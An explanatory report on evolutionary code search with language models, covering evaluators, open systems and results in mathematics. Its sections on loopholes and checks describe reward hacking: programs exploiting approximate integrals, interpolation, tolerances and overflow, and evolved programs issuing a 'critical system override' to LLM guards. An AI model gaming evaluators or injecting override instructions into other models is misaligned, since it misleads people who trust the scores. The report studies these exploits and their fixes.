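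A strong enough single model can beat a mixture of models, though not always. *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* (2026) searches for kernels, functions that a statistical model uses to measure how closely two data points are related. Replacing its mixture with GPT-6 Astra reduced prediction errors overall. Astra matched the best conventional method after one run, while the mixture needed about eight. In one test, however, Astra's kernels had about twice the error of the mixture's.

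### Whether better models gain more from the search

A stronger model may end with a better program without gaining more from the search, because it also starts with a better one. *RefineEvo* (2026) reports both the final result and the gain for programs that plan short routes through a set of cities. Across four models, evolution improved the best program by 7.77% to 11.88%, and the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, gained most. On a standard collection of route problems, Opus's error was 17.75% without evolution and 5.45% with it. With evolution, DeepSeek-V3's error was 11.54% and that of the much weaker GPT-4o-mini was 16.57%, both lower than Opus's error without evolution.

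These gains are measured from each model's initial programs, and the search then made many more model calls. The gains therefore include any improvement Opus would have made from repeated sampling alone.

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) removed that advantage by giving evolution and repeated sampling the same number of tokens. On two mathematical problems, evolution beat repeated sampling by about 14% on average with both GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. On three problems in computer systems, its average lead was about 2% with GPT-5-mini and 30% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gain depends on the model as well as the problem, but these were all cheaper models, and three are too few to show whether the gain changes with a model's ability.

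*Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* suggests why there may be no simple trend. A model that is too weak gains nothing, because the search has no useful programs to build on. In one of the paper's tests, the model had to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three was as large as possible. With Llama 3.1 8B, neither OpenEvolve nor CodeEvolve produced a valid arrangement in any run of 512 calls. With Qwen3-8B, OpenEvolve averaged 61% of the best published score and CodeEvolve averaged 52%.

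At the other extreme, rewriting programs adds little when the model can nearly solve the problem by repeated sampling. On a different problem about spacing points, repeatedly rewriting Qwen3-8B's best program beat repeated sampling by 0.102 after 128 calls, on a scale where the best published result is 1. The lead shrank to 0.016 as the scores approached 1. A more capable model might therefore gain less from rewriting on an easy problem and more on one that less capable models couldn't solve.

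A model's unaided score also only partly predicts how well it will search. Zhang and colleagues ran 15 models, including GPT-4o and several older or smaller ones, through the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks. Models that did better unaided generally finished higher, but some with nearly equal unaided scores finished far apart. The more successful models made frequent small improvements. How often a model improved on the best program so far explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as its unaided score did. This comparison is partly circular, since a run with more improvements will tend to finish higher, but the mixing experiment supports the same conclusion.

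The best search method may change with the model. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, tested 30 search designs on three problems with four models of 3 to 120 billion weights. No design was reliably best across all combinations of problem and model. If a new model gains less from a particular database than an old one did, the reason may be that the database suits the new model less well.

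## What is evolved and how it is scored

Before a search begins, a person decides what kind of program the database will hold and how the evaluator will score it. These choices determine how much computation each model call triggers and whether a high score means a program has solved the problem.

### Four things a program can be

For the 26 circles, the simplest choice is to evolve the solution itself, a list of 78 numbers. The model would then have to guess coordinates directly, and its ability to write code would help little.

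A constructor is a program that builds a solution by fixed rules, without searching. OpenEvolve's starting program, which places the circles in rings, is a constructor, and FunSearch evolves constructors for cap sets. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* explains their appeal with a graph problem: connect 50 points with as many lines as possible, without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. The best answer, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, can be generated by a short program, and many different programs produce it. A search that changes the graph one line at a time gets stuck on mediocre graphs, which often have no short description as code. Searching among short programs therefore favours orderly solutions.

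That is a disadvantage when the best solution is disorderly, like the record packing of 26 circles. Novikov and colleagues suspect that constructors suit highly symmetric solutions, and that evolving a search heuristic works better for others. A search heuristic is a program that looks for a good solution within a time limit, and it gets the score of the best solution it finds. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* calls this "search mode" and uses it whenever the aim is to find a good object rather than an explanation.

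In AlphaEvolve's "generalizer mode", the program must solve the problem for every size n, and the evaluator averages its scores over many sizes. One test problem was to find how far a stack of n blocks can lean over the edge of a table. The prompt included the scoring code but didn't name the problem. After one or two rounds, AlphaEvolve found the textbook answer, ½(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) block lengths, or about 1.04 for four blocks. On harder problems, a program can first solve small cases by brute force, and later prompts include those solutions so that the model can guess the pattern. Including only small cases worked better than including more data.

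### What search mode adds to each model call

An ordinary program can test a huge number of packings in the time a language model takes to write one reply. In search mode, the model therefore writes a heuristic instead of a single packing, and the heuristic runs for 100 or 1,000 seconds. At 10,000 candidates a second, a 1,000-second run would test ten million candidates after a single model call.

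The heuristic also starts from the best object that earlier heuristics found. Early in a run, programs that make large changes to a poor object tend to score higher, while later in the run, programs that fine-tune a good object do. Several heuristics in sequence often produce the final object.

This makes the programs harder to interpret. A heuristic's score depends on when it ran as well as on its code, and a program that returned its starting object unchanged would tie with the current best. Rerunning the last heuristic from a random start may not reproduce the record, though the record object is still easy to check.

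In circle packing, nearly all the numerical work is ordinary computation. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) includes a program, written by the open model gpt-oss-20b, that produced one of the best packings known. From each of 128 starting layouts, the program runs SLSQP, a standard optimisation method in a free software library, to adjust all 78 numbers subject to the 429 inequalities. It then tries up to 800 random changes and keeps those that do not reduce the sum. The code calls this last step simulated annealing, but that method would sometimes accept a worse packing. The model chose and combined these familiar methods. Beck and colleagues also found that programs could do better with more running time and no extra model calls, especially when the limit rose from 5 to 20 seconds.

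But the choice of heuristic can matter more than hardware speed. One problem in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* is to choose as many points as possible from a cubic grid with no five on a sphere or a plane. An earlier AI-assisted search had used a graphics processor. AlphaEvolve found larger sets on much slower ordinary processors, apparently because it tried thousands of unusual search methods until one suited the problem. This is evidence that the variety of the model's ideas helped, but it doesn't show whether repeated sampling without a database would have produced the same ideas.

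### Skeletons and human advice

FunSearch's skeleton for cap sets never adds a point that would complete a line, so every priority function yields a valid cap set and the search can't raise its score with an invalid one. The skeleton also excludes very little, since it builds the largest cap set if a function gives that set's points the highest priorities. It mainly affects which sets are easy to describe.

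The code that AlphaEvolve evolves can start as simply as a function that always returns the same number. But a skeleton that fixes too much can hold the search back. In an ablation on matrix multiplication, Novikov and colleagues let AlphaEvolve change only the loss function, the formula that the numerical optimiser minimises. With the same computing budget, the results were worse than when it could change the whole file.

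In engineering, evolving only a small part of a program can be a safeguard. In the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, AlphaEvolve evolved only the function that ranks the machines. The scheduler had already ruled out any machine that could not run the job, so a bad function could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine without enough memory.

People supply advice as well as the evaluator, the skeleton and the starting program. Preparing a problem for *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* took up to a few hours on average, and AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert in the subject. Advice helped, for example, on the Erdős discrepancy problem, which asks for a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which the running total of terms d, 2d, 3d and so on stays between −2 and 2 for every d. The longest possible sequence has 1,160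 terms. Without guidance, AlphaEvolve reached 200 before progress slowed. With a hint to make the sequence roughly multiplicative, so that term 15 is the product of terms 3 and 5, it reached 380 in the same time.

### Cascades, several scores and held-out tests

Running every program on the full test set wastes time because most rewrites are useless. An evaluation cascade orders the tests from easiest to hardest, and only programs that do well enough at one stage go on to the next. Suppose the full test takes 1,000 seconds and a ten-second test can weed out 90% of programs. For 1,000 programs, the cascade takes 110,000 seconds instead of a million. However, the short test may reject a program that is weak on small cases but strong on large ones.

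Additional scores can separate programs that tie on the main one. In matrix multiplication, the aim is to find a method that uses as few multiplications as possible. That count is a whole number and rarely improves, so Novikov and colleagues also scored the fraction of random starts from which a program reached its best result. A program that reaches its best result from half its starts is a better parent than one that reached it once by luck. AlphaEvolve can also use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to define in code, such as simplicity.

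A packing is finished once the evaluator has checked it, but a heuristic for future use also needs a test on held-out data that played no part in choosing it. Novikov and colleagues evolved a heuristic for dividing large matrix multiplications into blocks that suit Google's chips. They collected matrix sizes from real users, scored programs on half of them during the search, and tested the result on the other half. For the data-centre scheduler, they scored programs in a simulator on past workloads and tested the winner on more recent ones.

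A problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad shows what can go wrong without such a test. The task is to find the fewest rectangular tiles that cover an n-by-n grid but leave exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. When n is a perfect square, the answer is n + 2√n − 3, or 2,112 for n = 2,025. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, the researchers prompted AlphaEvolve for a method that works for every n, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for perfect squares, but the one the researchers then ran on every size gave inconsistent results on the others.

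Testing more sizes may not help if all of them are too small. Another problem is to find a set of N numbers modulo a prime p, with N about √p, that has both few different sums and few different products. The best known constructions keep the larger of the two counts to about N^1.5. With p near a billion, AlphaEvolve's sets did slightly better. The researchers concluded that the improvement occurred because N was small, about 32,000, and would disappear as N grew. Finitely many tests can suggest a formula for every size, but only a proof can establish it.

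### Loopholes in the evaluator

Reward hacking means raising the score without solving the problem. Evolutionary search is good at finding ways to do this because it tries thousands of programs and builds on whichever ones score well.

The first problem tried in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* concerned how far a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator computed integrals approximately. Every attempt ended with a highly irregular function and an impossibly high score. An approximate integral typically relies on the function's values at selected points, so narrow spikes at those points can make the area appear far larger than it is. On related problems, the researchers allowed only step functions, which are flat over intervals of equal width. The overlap between such a function and its shifted copy changes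 linearly between whole-step shifts, so a finite number of sums gives it exactly.

Another loophole arose in the problem of finding the smallest possible share of triangles in a large graph for every share of connected pairs. Each program supplied 100 graphs, and each graph gave one point on a chart. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which the search tried to minimise. Because of the straight lines, AlphaEvolve soon got an area smaller than the true minimum.

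The true curve bulges upwards between certain corners, so a straight line between two of them runs below it. One corner is at a connected share of 1/2, where a graph need have no triangles, and the next is at 2/3, where the smallest triangle share is 2/9. Halfway between them, the straight line gives 0.111, but the true minimum is 0.119. A program that placed its points well could therefore get credit for values that no graph can reach.

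The researchers closed the loophole with a proven limit on how fast the curve can rise. If a graph has connected share ρ and triangle share t, the minimum triangle share is at most t anywhere to the left of ρ, and at most t + 3(ρ′ − ρ) at any ρ′ to the right. The new evaluator took the lowest of these limits at each position. In the example, the midpoint now gets 0.222 from the right-hand corner and 0.25 from the left-hand one, so its value is 0.222. This is above the true minimum but is still a valid upper limit, and adding more graphs brings it down towards the true curve. With this score, the search converged on the correct answer.

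Checking a condition only at selected points can also let invalid solutions pass. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function (x − 0.55)² − 0.001 passes, although it is negative between about 0.52 and 0.58. For a problem with this kind of condition, the researchers compared a fast evaluator using ordinary decimal arithmetic with a slower, more reliable one using exact fractions.

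Language models make especially weak evaluators. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that questioned three guards in a logic puzzle to find a $110 prize, and cheap language models played the guards. Within minutes it had a strategy that would always win against guards who followed the rules, but the strategy earned only $83 on average because the models misunderstood its convoluted questions. Later programs raised the average to $110 by breaking the puzzle's rules. They announced a "critical system override" and told the guards to answer truthfully. In a second experiment, programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function by questioning a model that knew it, and some phrasings led the model to reveal the function. The researchers stopped this by accepting only "yes" or "no", but many of the answers were still wrong.

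### Checks against reward hacking

Beck and colleagues found reward hacking on a problem about sets of whole numbers, and strengthened the evaluators they had taken from OpenEvolve. They do not describe the exploit, but their code shows which routes they closed. The task is to choose a set U of non-negative whole numbers, including 0, that maximises

1 + log(|U − U| / |U + U|) / log(2 max U + 1).

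Here |U − U| is the number of different results from subtracting one member of U from another, and |U + U| is the number of different sums. The set {0, 1, 3} has seven differences and six sums, and scores 1.079. No valid set can score more than 1.25.

The new evaluator rejects any set whose members are not stored as whole numbers. Without that rule, a program could raise its score by dividing every member by 1,000. Dividing {0, 1, 3} this way leaves seven differences and six sums, but 2 max U + 1 falls from 7 to 1.006, and the formula gives 26.8.

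The evaluator also rejects sets that contain very large numbers. Computers store whole numbers in a fixed amount of space, and a result that does not fit wraps round to a different value. The smallest common format holds 0 to 255, so it would store 2 × 129 + 1 = 259 as 3. The same error in a larger format could shrink the denominator and inflate the score. Beck and colleagues convert every set to a 64-bit format and reject any whose largest member would overflow when doubled.

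For circle packing, the evaluator requires exactly 26 circles. Otherwise a ten-by-ten grid of circles with radius 0.05 would score 5. It also checks the edges of the square in two ways. The first check fails if any circle crosses an edge, and the second requires every circle to be inside. The two differ when a failed calculation produces the special value "not a number". Any size comparison with that value is false, so a circle with such a radius would pass the first check and fail the second.

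### Numerical tolerance

Computers round decimals, so two circles that exactly touch may appear to overlap slightly. Evaluators often allow for this with a small tolerance, which Beck and colleagues set to 10⁻¹⁰ in most of their runs. A program can exploit this by adding half the tolerance to every radius of a valid packing, which raises the sum of the radii by 1.3 × 10⁻⁹.

That is far too little to make a poor packing good, but enough to change the ranking of the records. With no overlap allowed, Beck and colleagues report a sum of 2.6359830849, which is 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ above the best earlier result in a paper. Two results on the web appeared higher but failed the strict check. After Beck and colleagues shrank the circles until each packing passed, one result fell below theirs and the other stayed ahead by 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. That margin is about three times the smallest difference that standard arithmetic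 can represent for numbers of this size. At this scale, even the order in which a program adds the numbers can determine whether a packing counts as valid.

Their evaluator for Erdős's minimum overlap problem, which asks for a function with a total area of 1 that overlaps as little as possible with shifted copies of its complement, has much looser tolerances. The printed check accepts an area that is off by 0.001 and a reported score that differs from the recomputed one by 0.0001. The improvement that Beck and colleagues report over AlphaEvolve is about 0.000025, which is smaller than either tolerance, so the check alone is not enough to determine which result is better. A fair ranking would need both functions and tighter limits.

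Some problems allow an exact check. A method for multiplying matrices has to give the right answer every time, so Novikov and colleagues rounded every number in a candidate to the nearest integer or half-integer before testing it. In other problems, making the check exact narrows the range of possible solutions. For a problem about points and lines, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* had to test whether a point lay exactly on a line, which rounded decimals cannot show. The researchers restricted the points to a grid of integers and the lines to rational slopes and intercepts. This made the check exact but excluded arrangements that no such grid can represent.

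### Scores too flat to climb

An accurate evaluator can be useless if nearly all programs get the same score. One example is the task of placing seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 so that each touches all the others. The obvious score is the number of touching pairs, out of 21. But a pair that misses by 0.001 then counts the same as a pair that misses by 50, so the score doesn't show when the search is getting close.

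*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* instead measured the distance d between the centre lines of each pair, which is 2 when the cylinders touch, and summed (2 − d)² over all pairs. Every small step toward contact then improved the score, and the search was faster and more successful. For seven cylinders the total fell to about 10⁻²³. This score had its own loophole, since nearly parallel cylinders can seem to meet very far away, where numerical errors matter more. The researchers therefore required every contact to lie inside a cube of side length 100.

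The discrepancy problem needed a similar adjustment. Sequence length is a whole number, so the evaluator added a fraction to it that depended on how many running totals went out of bounds at the next term. Two sequences of length 200 could then score differently.

A graded score can also lead a search towards something worthless. Sidorenko's conjecture is an inequality about patterns in graphs, and completely uniform graphs give exact equality. A search that only tries to close the gap between the two sides would settle on those graphs. Researchers looking for a counterexample therefore penalised anything close to uniform, but they still found no counterexample.

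A search can also reach a nearly perfect score on a problem that has no solution. One problem is to arrange 17 points, no three in a line, so that no six of them form a convex hexagon. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement with just one such hexagon, but mathematicians have proved that every such arrangement has at least one.

### Tasks without an adequate evaluator

Some tasks have no score that is accurate, graded and practical to compute for thousands of programs. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments, which rules out much of laboratory science unless a simulator can replace the experiment.

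Claims about every possible case are also hard to score. In 11 dimensions, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one of the same size is between 593 and 868. An evaluator can check an arrangement of 594 spheres, which would raise the lower limit. Lowering the upper limit takes a proof that covers all arrangements, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* had no way to search for strong limits of that kind. Software can check a formal proof exactly, but a verdict of valid or invalid does not distinguish a nearly complete proof from a poor one. Evolving proofs this way would require partial credit that rises as a proof gets closer to completion.

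Other goals, such as an illuminating theory or a design that is pleasant to use, depend on human judgement. A language model can grade these, but a search that runs for thousands of rounds may find programs that get high grades without meeting the goal, as happened in the guard puzzle.

The computing and time needed for evaluation also limit the search. FunSearch needed evaluations of at most 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing to evaluate each program, but at that rate 1,000 programs take 100,000 hours. Running evaluations in parallel shortens the wait for each generation, but a child program can't build on its parent's score until the parent has been evaluated. If a result takes a month to observe, a line of programs can pass through only 12 generations in a year.

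## Open versions, and versions that also train the model

Google has not released AlphaEvolve's code, so most independent evidence about this kind of search comes from open systems. OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve keep the model frozen, as AlphaEvolve does. Other systems train the model during the search, which stores some of the progress in its weights.

### OpenEvolve

Asankhaya Sharma announced OpenEvolve on 20 May 2025, six days after Google announced AlphaEvolve. The announcement, *OpenEvolve* (2025), gives two examples of replicating AlphaEvolve's results. On the 26-circle packing problem, OpenEvolve came close to AlphaEvolve's score with a two-stage search. It first prompted for a program that places the circles by fixed rules, and later for a search heuristic that could start from the resulting packing.

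According to *ThetaEvolve*, OpenEvolve's usual settings limit it to 70 programs on five islands and favor parents from an archive of the best 25. Each island's grid limits duplicates, and the user decides how to divide calls among models.

The amount of computation a run needs depends mostly on the model and the number of programs. Using a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, OpenEvolve took 63.6 hours to generate 204,800 programs. ThetaEvolve, which is built on OpenEvolve but batches its requests, took 5.4 hours. Short runs can also make a weak model look worse than it is. On the circle-packing problem, 512 programs raised this model's score from 0.96 to an average of only 1.10, while 307,200 programs raised it to 2.13.

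*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) also uses OpenEvolve to look for grids that contain as many ones as possible without a forbidden pattern.

### ShinkaEvolve

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, designed ShinkaEvolve to need fewer programs. Its main rule for choosing parents, given in *ShinkaEvolve*, takes account of how often the search has already tried each one. A program's chance of selection is proportional to

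σ(λ(F − m)) / (1 + N),

where F is its score, m is the median score on its island, N is the number of children it has had, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). For the circles, λ was 10. Suppose the median is 2.50. A program that scores 2.63 starts with a weight of 0.79, which falls to 0.08 after nine children. An untried program at the median has a weight of 0.5, so it is now about six times as likely to be the next parent. FunSearch would keep returning to the leader.

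ShinkaEvolve also filters out duplicates before evaluating them. It turns each new program into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the code's content, and compares it with the embeddings of the other programs on the island. If the similarity to any of them exceeds 0.95, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful. In an ablation on the circle-packing problem, the embedding filter helped substantially, while adding the language model judge helped only slightly.

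The bandit algorithm that allocates calls among models uses a reward that grows exponentially with the improvement in score, so one large improvement counts for more than several small ones with the same total.

In ShinkaEvolve's circle-packing run, five models wrote programs over 150 generations. The best packing scored 2.635983, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.635863. The evaluator allowed overlaps of up to 10⁻⁶, but the packing still beat AlphaEvolve's after Sakana AI shrank every radius by 10⁻⁸ to remove the overlaps. When the evaluator allowed no overlap during the search, ShinkaEvolve needed more programs and reached 2.635978. The 150-generation run may have used more than 150 model calls, because the system can call a model again when an edit fails.

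For a 2025 programming contest, Sakana AI spent about $60 on a run of 320 programs, or 19 cents each. Gideoni and colleagues have since tested ShinkaEvolve against much simpler methods.

### CodeEvolve

Henrique Assumpção and colleagues, at the Brazilian company Inter&Co and two universities, built *CodeEvolve*, which alternates between refining good programs and exploring. A 2026 system of the same name is unrelated.

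When refining, CodeEvolve ranks the programs on an island and picks a parent with probability proportional to 1 divided by its rank. With ten programs, the best has a 34% chance, the second 17% and the last 3%. Only the order matters, so the units of the score have no effect, unlike in FunSearch. The prompt includes the parent's recent ancestors and a few other programs. When exploring, CodeEvolve picks a parent at random, regardless of rank, and first has a model rewrite the instructions. It explores in 20% of steps at the start and in up to 50% when progress stalls.

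*CodeEvolve* presents refinement and exploration as complementary, but in its results for packing 32 circles, refinement succeeded more often throughout. Among the weakest quarter of parents, refinement produced a better program 74% of the time and exploration 42%. Among the strongest quarter, the rates were 13% and 0%. If exploration helps, it probably does so by adding variety.

CodeEvolve limits duplicates by keeping a MAP-Elites archive and letting each program migrate only once. The user sets how it divides calls among models. In the tests with Google's Gemini 2.5, the cheaper Flash model did all the exploration and 60% of the refinement, and Pro did the other 40% of the refinement. The best runs on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems cost $17 to $77 each with Gemini, and $2 to $27 with the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B.

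With the better of those two setups for each problem, CodeEvolve matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of the nine. All five involve packing circles or spacing points, and its largest margin was about 0.06%. CodeEvolve fell short on two hexagon packings and two autocorrelation inequalities. On one of the inequalities, it reached 0.881, compared with AlphaEvolve's 0.961.

Assumpção and colleagues also ran each of the three open systems three times with Qwen3-Coder-30B and the same budget. CodeEvolve had the best result on six of the nine problems. On the 26-circle problem it averaged 2.636, compared with 2.550 for OpenEvolve and 2.476 for ShinkaEvolve. ShinkaEvolve's average is below the simple grid's 2.541, even though its developers had beaten AlphaEvolve with it. Its bandit chooses between models and here had only one, and developers usually know best how to tune their own system. A record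 set with one group of models is therefore a poor guide to how a system will do with another.

### What outsiders cannot reproduce

Google has not published the size of AlphaEvolve's database, nor its selection probabilities, grid features or number of islands. *ThetaEvolve* compared databases of 70, 1,000 and 10,000 programs. Up to about 20,000 generated programs, the smallest could improve faster because it reused its best programs more often. After that it gained little, while the larger ones kept improving. An imitation with a database of the wrong size could therefore understate what AlphaEvolve does in a long run.

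Google did publish a starting program and prompt for one autocorrelation inequality, which allows a closer comparison. The previous human record was 1.5097, and lower is better. From the same starting point, the open system ThetaEvolve reached 1.5068 with a frozen model of 8 billion weights, and AlphaEvolve reached 1.5032. ThetaEvolve made a little under half of AlphaEvolve's improvement, but the two systems differed in both model and search.

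A published evaluator also lets outsiders find mistakes. For another autocorrelation inequality, the score should use the largest absolute value in a list of numbers. AlphaEvolve's code instead used the absolute value of the largest number. For a list containing only 3 and −5, the correct value is 5, but the code would return 3. *ThetaEvolve* corrects the formula, so its scores on that problem are not comparable with AlphaEvolve's.

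### Training during the search

A frozen model doesn't learn from the programs it writes, so its chance of writing a useless one from the same prompt never falls. EvoTune, ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover train the model during the search with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make outputs with high rewards more likely. They use the evaluator's scores to set the rewards. Beck and colleagues perturb the weights instead of training them.

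Surina, Mansouri and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs*, describe EvoTune, which adds training to a database like FunSearch's. The model writes eight outputs for each prompt. After every 400 prompts, EvoTune pairs better outputs with worse ones from the same prompt. It then trains the model by direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from such pairs. For each pair, the training tries to reduce

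−log σ(β [π₀(y₋)/π(y₋) − π₀(y₊)/π(y₊)]).

The better output is y₊ and the worse is y₋. The original model gives each output a probability π₀, the trained model gives it a probability π, and β is 0.4. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the formula gives 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better output and halves that of the worse one, the value falls to 0.44. Each round of training restarts from the original weights and uses pairs from the whole search.

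Surina and colleagues tested three models with 1 to 3.8 billion weights. They compared EvoTune with the same kind of search using frozen weights, giving each method 22,400 outputs and averaging over ten runs. One task was to evolve a rule for fitting items into as few bins as possible. With Llama 3.2 1B, the best program used 3.61% more bins than a theoretical minimum with frozen weights and 3.23% more with training. With Granite 3.1 2B, the figures were 2.96% and 2.85%, a difference of about one standard error. These comparisons don't count the computation used for training.

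ThetaEvolve uses a database of 10,000 programs and trains the model after every 512 new programs, 16 from each of 32 parents. Its training method, GRPO, compares each program's reward with the average for the 16 programs from the same parent, and makes the model more likely to generate those above the average. ThetaEvolve also penalises copies of stored programs, because the model could otherwise get a high reward by repeating the best program so far.

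The table shows the average of the best scores from three runs. The frozen runs generated between 1.5 and 3 times as many programs as the trained ones. The determinant problem is to fill a 29-by-29 grid with 1s and −1s so that its determinant is as large as possible.

| Problem | Better score | Weights in model | Frozen | Trained |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 26 circles | Higher | 1.5 billion | 2.099 | 2.350 |
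| 26 circles | Higher | 8 billion | 2.635954 | 2.635984 |
| Determinant | Higher | 1.5 billion | 0.492 | 0.481 |
| Determinant | Higher | 8 billion | 0.552 | 0.570 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 8 billion | 0.942 | 0.944 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.5 billion | 1.677 | 1.641 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 8 billion | 1.549 | 1.521 |

Training gave the better average in six of the seven comparisons, even with fewer programs. In circle packing, training helped the smaller model far more than the larger one, but the smaller model's best trained run scored 2.523, still below the simple grid. The 8-billion-weight model beat AlphaEvolve's packing without any training, so training cannot explain that gain.

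Training the model without the database, so that every attempt started from the initial program, gave worse results than using a frozen model with the database. *ThetaEvolve* attributes this to the model rarely writing an advanced program in one step, which leaves it few successes to learn from.

After training on the circles, the smaller model also did better than the original on problems it had not trained on, even with its new weights frozen. A record from a training run therefore comes from an altered model and does not show what the original weights could have reached with a database.

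### Average score against best score

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, which suits a model that people use repeatedly, but a search for a record needs only one exceptional program. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, argue that training for the average can push a model towards safe programs and away from risky ones that might break the record.

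Suppose the record is 100. A safe strategy always scores 95. A risky one has a 1% chance of scoring 101 and otherwise scores 50, for an average of about 50.5. Training for the average favours the safe strategy, which never breaks the record. In 500 attempts, the risky strategy would have a 99.3% chance of breaking it at least once.

EvoTune's results fit this argument. Nearly every training run raised the average score, but Surina and colleagues needed more careful tuning to improve the best programs. They chose their training formula partly because it keeps the outputs varied. In a test on bin packing, training with this formula produced better programs than training with the more common version.

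ThetaEvolve can favour exceptional programs by scaling scores to a range of 0 to 1 and cubing them, so a program halfway up the scale gets only an eighth of the top reward. Cubing suited the larger model, but the smaller one rarely scored near the top and did better with uncubed rewards on a narrower scale.

TTT-Discover, the system that Yuksekgonul and colleagues built, changes the training goal itself. Instead of the average reward R, it maximises

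log E[exp(βR)],

where E is the average over the model's outputs. When β is small, this ranks strategies much as the average does, and as β grows the highest rewards dominate. In the example above, the safe strategy wins by 9.5 to 6.0 at β = 0.1, but the risky one wins by 96.4 to 95 at β = 1. A large β can make early training unstable, and a small one gives too weak a signal once improvements become tiny. TTT-Discover therefore adjusts β for each starting solution, limiting how far one update can move the model.

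It also chooses parents by their best results. Each stored solution gets a priority of

Q + cP√(1 + T)/(1 + n),

where Q is the highest reward among its children, or its own reward if it has none. P is larger for solutions that rank higher, n counts how often the search has built on the solution or its descendants, T is the total number of such attempts, and c sets the weight given to less-explored solutions. One excellent child is enough to keep a parent in use, even if the rest are poor.

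Yuksekgonul and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to generate 512 outputs in each of 50 rounds, for about $500 per run. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, where lower is better, they improved the best AI result from 0.380924 to 0.380876. They also report significant improvements over ThetaEvolve with the same model and computing budget. Both systems train the model, so the comparison supports the new goal and parent rule but does not measure the gain from training.

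The TTT-Discover paper compares its method with two that keep the weights frozen, repeated sampling and OpenEvolve, using the same model and the same number of outputs (25,600) for each. OpenEvolve was at a disadvantage because its prompts grew so long that many replies reached the length limit before the model had finished.

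## What the searches found in mathematics

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve have both beaten published records in mathematics, though other methods have since surpassed several of their results. These records measure improvement over the earlier literature, so they don't show how much better each system does than the same model without a database.

### A larger cap set

A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line. Each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, and lines wrap around at the edges, so three different points are on a line exactly when their values in each coordinate are all equal or all different. In two dimensions there are nine points, and a cap set can contain at most four of them, for example (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Adding (2,2) would complete a line with (0,0) and (1,1).

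Mathematicians know the largest possible size of a cap set only up to six dimensions, where it is 112. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points to choose from, and the largest known cap set had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512. Only 4 of its 140 runs succeeded. At that rate, 24 runs give an even chance of at least one success, and 80 runs give a 90% chance.

FunSearch produced a short program and a list of points, so people could study how the set was built. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that a point's priority depended on whether the same value appeared at matching positions counted from its two ends. They simplified the code by hand to get an explicit description of the set, which shares some features with the best set in six dimensions.

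### How fast cap sets grow

Mathematicians care more about how quickly the largest cap set grows with the number of dimensions. Pairing every point of one cap set with every point of another gives a cap set in the combined dimensions, so a set of s points in n dimensions guarantees growth by a factor of at least s^(1/n) per dimension. The capacity is the best rate that cap sets can guarantee in this way. The 112-point set in six dimensions gives a rate of 2.196, while FunSearch's 512-point set in eight gives only 2.181, so the new set did not by itself improve the lower bound on capacity.

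Better bounds come from admissible sets, which are used to combine small cap sets into large ones. According to *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), Yves Edel used them to reach a bound of 2.2173 in 2004. Fred Tyrrell raised this to 2.2180 in 2023 with a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions.

FunSearch first found a full admissible set of 12-digit strings with seven non-zero digits each, which raised the bound to 2.2184. The evolved code treated the 12 positions as four groups of three (0, 4 and 8; 1, 5 and 9; and so on). The researchers checked the set and found that rotating the digits within any group left it unchanged, so if one string belongs to the set, up to 80 others must too.

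They then restricted the search to sets with this kind of symmetry. A program could now accept or reject a whole family of strings at once, which made it feasible to search longer strings. FunSearch found the full 15-digit set described earlier, which gave a bound of 2.2194. It then found a partial 24-digit set, with 237,984 of the 346,104 strings in a full set, which gave a bound of 2.2202. About four fifths of the total improvement over Tyrrell's bound therefore came after people had read the code and changed the search space.

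Even in the smaller search space, the last steps were slow. *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (Davis, 2024) reports figures obtained from the FunSearch team for the best run on the 15-digit set. The starting program was 1,161 strings short of a full set. The gap fell to 468 after 840 model calls and to 75 after 88,548. Closing it took another 1.64 million calls, about 95% of the total.

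FunSearch no longer holds the record for capacity. *X-evolve* (2025), another search that uses a language model, reached 2.2203 with a partial set of 27-digit strings. Eric Naslund announced a bound of 2.22175 in September 2026. Two months later, Lu (2026) proved in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* that the capacity is above 2.2292.

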